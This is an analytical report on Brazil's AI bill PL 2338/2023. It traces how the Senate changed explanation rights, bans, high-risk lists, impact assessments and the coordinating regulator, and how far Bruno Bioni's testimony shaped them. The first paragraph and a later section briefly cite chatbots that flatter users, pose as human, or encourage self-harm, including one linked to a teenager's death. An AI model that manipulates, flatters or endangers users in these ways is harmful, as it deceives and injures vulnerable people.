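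The proposed right to object responds to companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta, which changed their terms to allow themselves to train AI on users' data by default. The LGPD already includes a right to object, but the paper calls it largely ineffective in practice. To support the right against manipulation, the paper cites chatbots that flatter users, systems that seem human (a particular worry with children), and heavy use that may lead some people into paranoia or a distorted sense of reality. Developers would have to design interactive systems to limit the impression of a human personality.

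These two rights are unfinished by Bioni's 2023 standard that a principle needs a procedure. The draft does not define abusive manipulation or set out how someone would prove it. It also has no rule for personal data that a company has already used in training, although the new right was added because an existing one was weakly enforced.

The right to participate, set out in article 6, has more procedures to support it. Assessors would have to consider affected people's interests and objections, identify specific risks to vulnerable groups and invite those groups to take part. The paper draws on the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, who argue that affected people should count as holders of rights and not merely as stakeholders. Letting civil organisations act for affected people makes sense, since few rejected job applicants could assess an algorithm alone. It would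 also give organisations like Data Privacy Brasil a formal role in the process, and deputies could fairly take that interest into account.

### Who the deputies heard

Rodrigues and colleagues counted the outside speakers at 11 hearings between 10 June and 30 September 2025. Of these speakers, 33.1% came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. Rodrigues and colleagues classed Bioni under civil society. His own organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, published their count.

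The four figures, which are averages of the shares at each hearing, add up to only 97.4%. The study's tables give 17.6% for the technical and scientific community, which brings the total to 100%.

The study's sector labels affect its results more than its arithmetic does. Under the study's stated rule, associations made up only of industry members count as private, but it puts the record industry's Pró-Música Brasil and the book publishers' union SNEL under civil society. It lists the telecommunications association Conexis as private in one table and as civil society in another. Moving all three to the private sector would raise that sector's share to about 38% and cut civil society's to about 17%, which would strengthen the study's criticism that business voices predominated.

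The count also leaves out a public hearing on 10 September 2025, chaired by the deputy Reginaldo Lopes. The hearing is recorded in the Chamber's official transcript but does not appear in the study's tables.

The study is less reliable on the direction of opinion. Rodrigues and colleagues write that the hearings made clear that regulation and innovation reinforce each other, but they also report that some speakers feared new costs and barriers to entry. What they say regulation should achieve closely follows a sentence in the July article by Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, so it isn't independent support for that article's argument.

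The study's tables list Bioni only once, for 10 June. It is unconfirmed whether he also addressed deputies in earlier years, when the Chamber was considering PL 21/2020.

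## What happened to the provisions Bioni defended?

All five main provisions that Bruno Bioni defended in 2023 were still in PL 2338/2023 when the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but senators had changed each one. They narrowed the right to an explanation, loosened the rules on assessing risk, lengthened the list of banned uses, and named the coordinating regulator. The Chamber of Deputies was still drafting its own version in June 2026, so this comparison uses the Senate's text.

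### Three versions of the bill

Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, examined ten bills in his report of 18 June 2024, *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024). He found PL 2338/2023 the most comprehensive because it had practical rules as well as general principles. He thought it already covered most of what PL 21/2020 and the other principles-based bills contained. He used PL 2338/2023 as the base for a substitute text and recommended shelving the other nine bills.

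Gomes kept the rights-based and risk-based approaches, the two upper risk tiers, impact assessment and a designated authority. He dropped the jurists' special liability rules and let the civil and consumer codes govern compensation for damage, which he thought they had already proved adequate to do.

The text changed several more times before December. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reviews the version that the CTIA approved on 5 December. Zanatta and Rielli wrote it for Data Privacy Brasil, which campaigned for the bill, so their judgements need more caution than their description of the provisions. On 10 December the full Senate changed only the wording of article 44, according to the official history of Pacheco's bill.

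| Provision | Original bill, 2023 | Gomes's text, June 2024 | Senate text, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of affected people | Explanation for any system; contestation and human review if the effect is significant | All three for high-risk systems and those with relevant legal effects | All three for high-risk systems only |
| Forbidden uses | Harmful manipulation, exploiting weaknesses, social scoring by the state | Adds autonomous weapons, child sexual abuse material and predicting crime from personal profiles | Same main bans |
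| High-risk uses | Includes recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification | Drops credit scoring as a separate item and most biometrics; adds recommendation systems that maximise engagement | Drops recommendation systems |
| Power to revise the lists | Regulator can add to both lists | SIA can revise the high-risk list | Same, with a stronger duty to give reasons |
| Risk and impact assessment | Preliminary assessment compulsory; detailed impact assessment for high risk | Same basic duties | Preliminary assessment voluntary; companies choose their own method for the impact assessment, above a short minimum |
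| Coordinating regulator | Executive chooses a central authority | Executive chooses the SIA's coordinator | ANPD coordinates the SIA |

### Fewer people can demand an explanation

The right to an explanation was narrowed the most. Under Pacheco's original bill, it applied to any AI system. In June, Gomes limited it to high-risk systems and those with "relevant legal effects", meaning negative legal consequences for someone's fundamental rights. The December text kept it only for high-risk systems. It also dropped a general right to human participation in AI decisions, which the June text had given to everyone affected.

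Bioni's example of CV screening came through well. Recruitment stayed on the high-risk list, so a rejected applicant would keep all three rights.

A bank customer who is refused a loan is in a weaker position. Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, had proposed removing credit scoring from the high-risk list. Gomes refused, writing that credit scoring undeniably had important consequences for the people affected. But the list in Gomes's June text doesn't mention credit, and neither does the December list as Zanatta and Rielli give it. The omission may be a drafting error. Unless the regulator added credit scoring, the customer would have to argue that a loan is an essential private service, a category that stayed on the list.

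The later texts also drop the original bill's fixed deadlines for responding to people who use these rights. They require an answer within a "reasonable" time and leave the regulator to set the limits. Bioni had told senators that principles need procedures, and by that standard the rights are now weaker even for people who still have them.

### More bans and a different high-risk list

Senators did not resolve an overlap between the longer list of forbidden uses and the list of high-risk uses, which the law allows. The law bans systems that assess people's characteristics or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime, but the high-risk list includes systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences from profiles of individuals. A regulator or court would have to work out where the ban ends.

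Live facial recognition in public places moved onto the forbidden list, but in one respect the new rule is looser. The original bill required a separate federal law before police could use the technology. Gomes's text instead sets out four exceptions that need no further law:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation and only if no other means of proof is available;
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
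- crimes in progress with a maximum sentence above two years;
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants or other restrictive court orders.

The last exception is broad, because finding one wanted person in a crowd requires scanning everyone in it. An official must still review the system's match, which offers some protection against the wrongful arrests Bioni had mentioned to senators. Zanatta and Rielli write that Data Privacy Brasil opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024.

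Gomes also removed most other biometric identification from the high-risk list. He reasoned that mass use had shown these systems generally lack the potential to cause significant harm, but he gave no figures.

In June, Gomes went further than the original bill by classing large-scale content recommendation as high risk if it aimed to maximise the time people spent on a service. This was the closest the bill came to Bioni's example of addiction among children and adolescents. Gomes removed the item in December because he now found it too generic and a possible threat to freedom of expression, according to the Senado Federal transcript of the committee's final meeting.

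He also rejected an amendment that would have classed large-scale content distribution on services open to minors as high risk. He reasoned that the bill already banned systems for producing child sexual abuse material, but such material is a different harm from compulsive use.

Zanatta and Rielli argue that another ban, on inducing harmful behaviour, would cover chatbots that imitate fictional characters and encourage users to harm themselves. They cite the death of a 14-year-old in the United States after compulsive use of such a chatbot. Their reading is plausible for a product designed to have this effect, but harder to apply to one meant as entertainment.

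### Who can revise the lists

Viana had also proposed deleting the regulator's power to update the risk lists, a power Bioni had praised. Gomes rejected this too, because new uses of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate. But he kept the power only for the high-risk list, so adding a forbidden use would now take a new law.

The June text made clear that a use could also move to a lower tier, which the original bill had left unclear. Sector regulators could list uses that were not high risk, and companies could petition for their systems to stay out of the category. Any change to the list would need an analysis of its likely impact and a procedure that guaranteed "social participation". The text did not specify what form participation would take or which groups had to be involved.

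Several senators tried again in December to change the rules on risk categories. Gomes replied that the high-risk list had to remain open, or regulation would become static. He also argued that a company with a dangerous use of AI that nobody had listed in advance would have an unfair advantage over companies already under the rules. But he accepted that regulators needed less discretion, and strengthened their duty to justify additions to the list.

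### Lighter assessments and a named coordinator

The preliminary assessment of a system's risk, which was compulsory in June, had become voluntary by December. Gomes said he had loosened the assessment rules considerably to respect and encourage economic freedom. He also accepted parts of ten amendments to remove what he called excessive requirements on algorithmic impact assessment.

The June text prescribed four stages for an impact assessment and listed what it had to record. The Senate's text replaced these with a few minimum requirements and let companies design the rest of the method. Companies must still assess high-risk systems before release and publish the conclusions. Data Privacy Brasil later asked deputies to restore the mandatory preliminary assessment and a fuller set of minimum requirements for the method.

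Bioni's idea of a coordinator working with sector regulators fared better. Gomes created the SIA in June and sent disputes between its members to the federal government's mediation and conciliation chamber, a procedure the original bill lacked. By December the text named the ANPD as coordinator and made clear that the ANPD would regulate an economic activity directly only if no sector agency covered it.

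This gives the coordinator less power than a single AI regulator would have. But it preserves Bioni's main point about common standards, because the coordinator can issue binding general rules with the SIA's other members.

### How the Senate reached its vote

Senators had proposed 198 amendments and withdrawn four of them by the time the CTIA voted. Gomes read out revised versions on 4 July and 28 November and presented another on 3 December.

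Zanatta and Rielli report that, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, Gomes removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments from the November version. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported the text but called the changes a setback for workers' rights. Gomes later rejected further amendments on labour, saying that the bill contained minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the subject.

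The last disputes concerned online speech and copyright. Marcos Rogério, a senator from the opposition Liberal Party, objected to provisions on "information integrity", the reliability and accuracy of information. He asked who would decide what was reliable, and warned of a "ministry of truth". Gomes, from the same party, removed information integrity from the criteria for adding high-risk uses and deleted a related article on generative AI. He also added an article that left the regulation of online content to separate legislation.

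But he kept the copyright rules, which Marcos Rogério wanted in a separate law. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, praised the rules and read out the names of well-known artists who supported the report. Rodrigues accepted the committee vote but said he wanted to reopen, in the full Senate, some of the changes on online speech. Humberto Costa, of the governing Workers' Party, also defended information integrity but said the report was what could be built at that moment.

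The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the party blocs had reached an agreement before the committee voted on 5 December. Viana, who was chairing, said there was consensus for a symbolic vote, which has no roll call. He put the report to the vote and declared it approved.

The full Senate repeated this on a larger scale on 10 December. Senators had submitted another 45 amendments. They withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the rest. The Liberal Party, the Workers' Party and the Progressistas had each asked for a separate vote on one amendment, but senators withdrew all three requests. The official history gives no vote tally and records only that senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta were opposed, so Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) was wrong to call the approval unanimous.

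A deal like this makes it hard to tell how much support any one provision had. A senator might have wanted a stronger right to an explanation and still accepted the whole text to save the copyright rules.

### Where the bill stands in the Chamber

Carneiro and Fernandes recorded in *Informação Técnica* that the special committee was still holding a regional seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025, the day before Aguinaldo Ribeiro's opinion was due.

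In June 2026, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted talks with the Senate first.

Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported that Ribeiro asked Congress to give priority to a bill on incentives for data centres but ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill. That exclusion was his clearest public position that month. He had not yet announced a text showing what he intended for Bioni's five provisions.

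Other bills may take over parts of the subject. Jornal Empresas & Negócios described a companion bill from the executive that would create the SIA, so the coordinating regulator may depend on two votes. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee also approved a bill on consumers' rights regarding AI, which is separate from PL 2338/2023. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) lists human review of automated decisions among the bill's provisions, along with transparency, deletion of data and audits against discrimination.

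Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August 2026, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the Chamber has voted since, or whether Ribeiro has presented his report.

### Did the testimony make a difference?

In his June report, Gomes thanked the members of the Commission of Jurists as a group for their "fearless" effort. He also thanked about 30 organisations, including Brasscom, Ibrac and the ANPD, but not Data Privacy Brasil. At the December meeting, he thanked Laura Schertel Mendes by name. He did not mention Bioni either time. These omissions are only weak evidence against Bioni's influence, because the list of organisations ends with "among others" and Gomes had invited all the jurists to send changes to the committee's staff.

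The influence of the jurists' draft is much better documented. Gomes wrote that Pacheco's bill had used most of the draft, and he then based his own text on that bill. Bioni had coordinated the writing of the draft's risk and impact assessment provisions in 2022, and he probably affected the law more through that work than through his ten minutes before the CTIA.

Some of the changes match what Bioni asked for in 2023. He wanted clearer accountability for the regulator, and in December 2024 Gomes strengthened "accountability" for the regulator's decisions to add high-risk uses. But Gomes attributed the change to an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus and said its purpose was legal certainty. The change also covers only one of the regulator's powers, while Bioni had spoken of its duties in general.

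The provision for a coordinating regulator could also have come from any of several sources. The ANPD had asked the CTIA for a central role. Zanatta and Rielli write that businesses in several sectors wanted existing agencies to share the work to avoid concentrating power in a new one. Bioni had also made a compatible argument outside the hearing, in a 2023 study with Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes that described a general law as a common foundation for sector rules.

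The provisions that survived also don't suggest that Bioni's speech influenced the bill. Gomes kept the measures to promote innovation, which Bioni had left out of his speech, and weakened the assessment rules that Bioni had defended. The stated reasons for the late changes were mostly economic freedom, legal certainty and freedom of expression, and the amendments Gomes cited came from senators.

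Gomes also received written submissions. The consumer institute Idec (2024) sent him comments on a preliminary version on 8 May 2024, and he included Idec in his thanks the following month. His thanks show that he received help, but not which article it changed.
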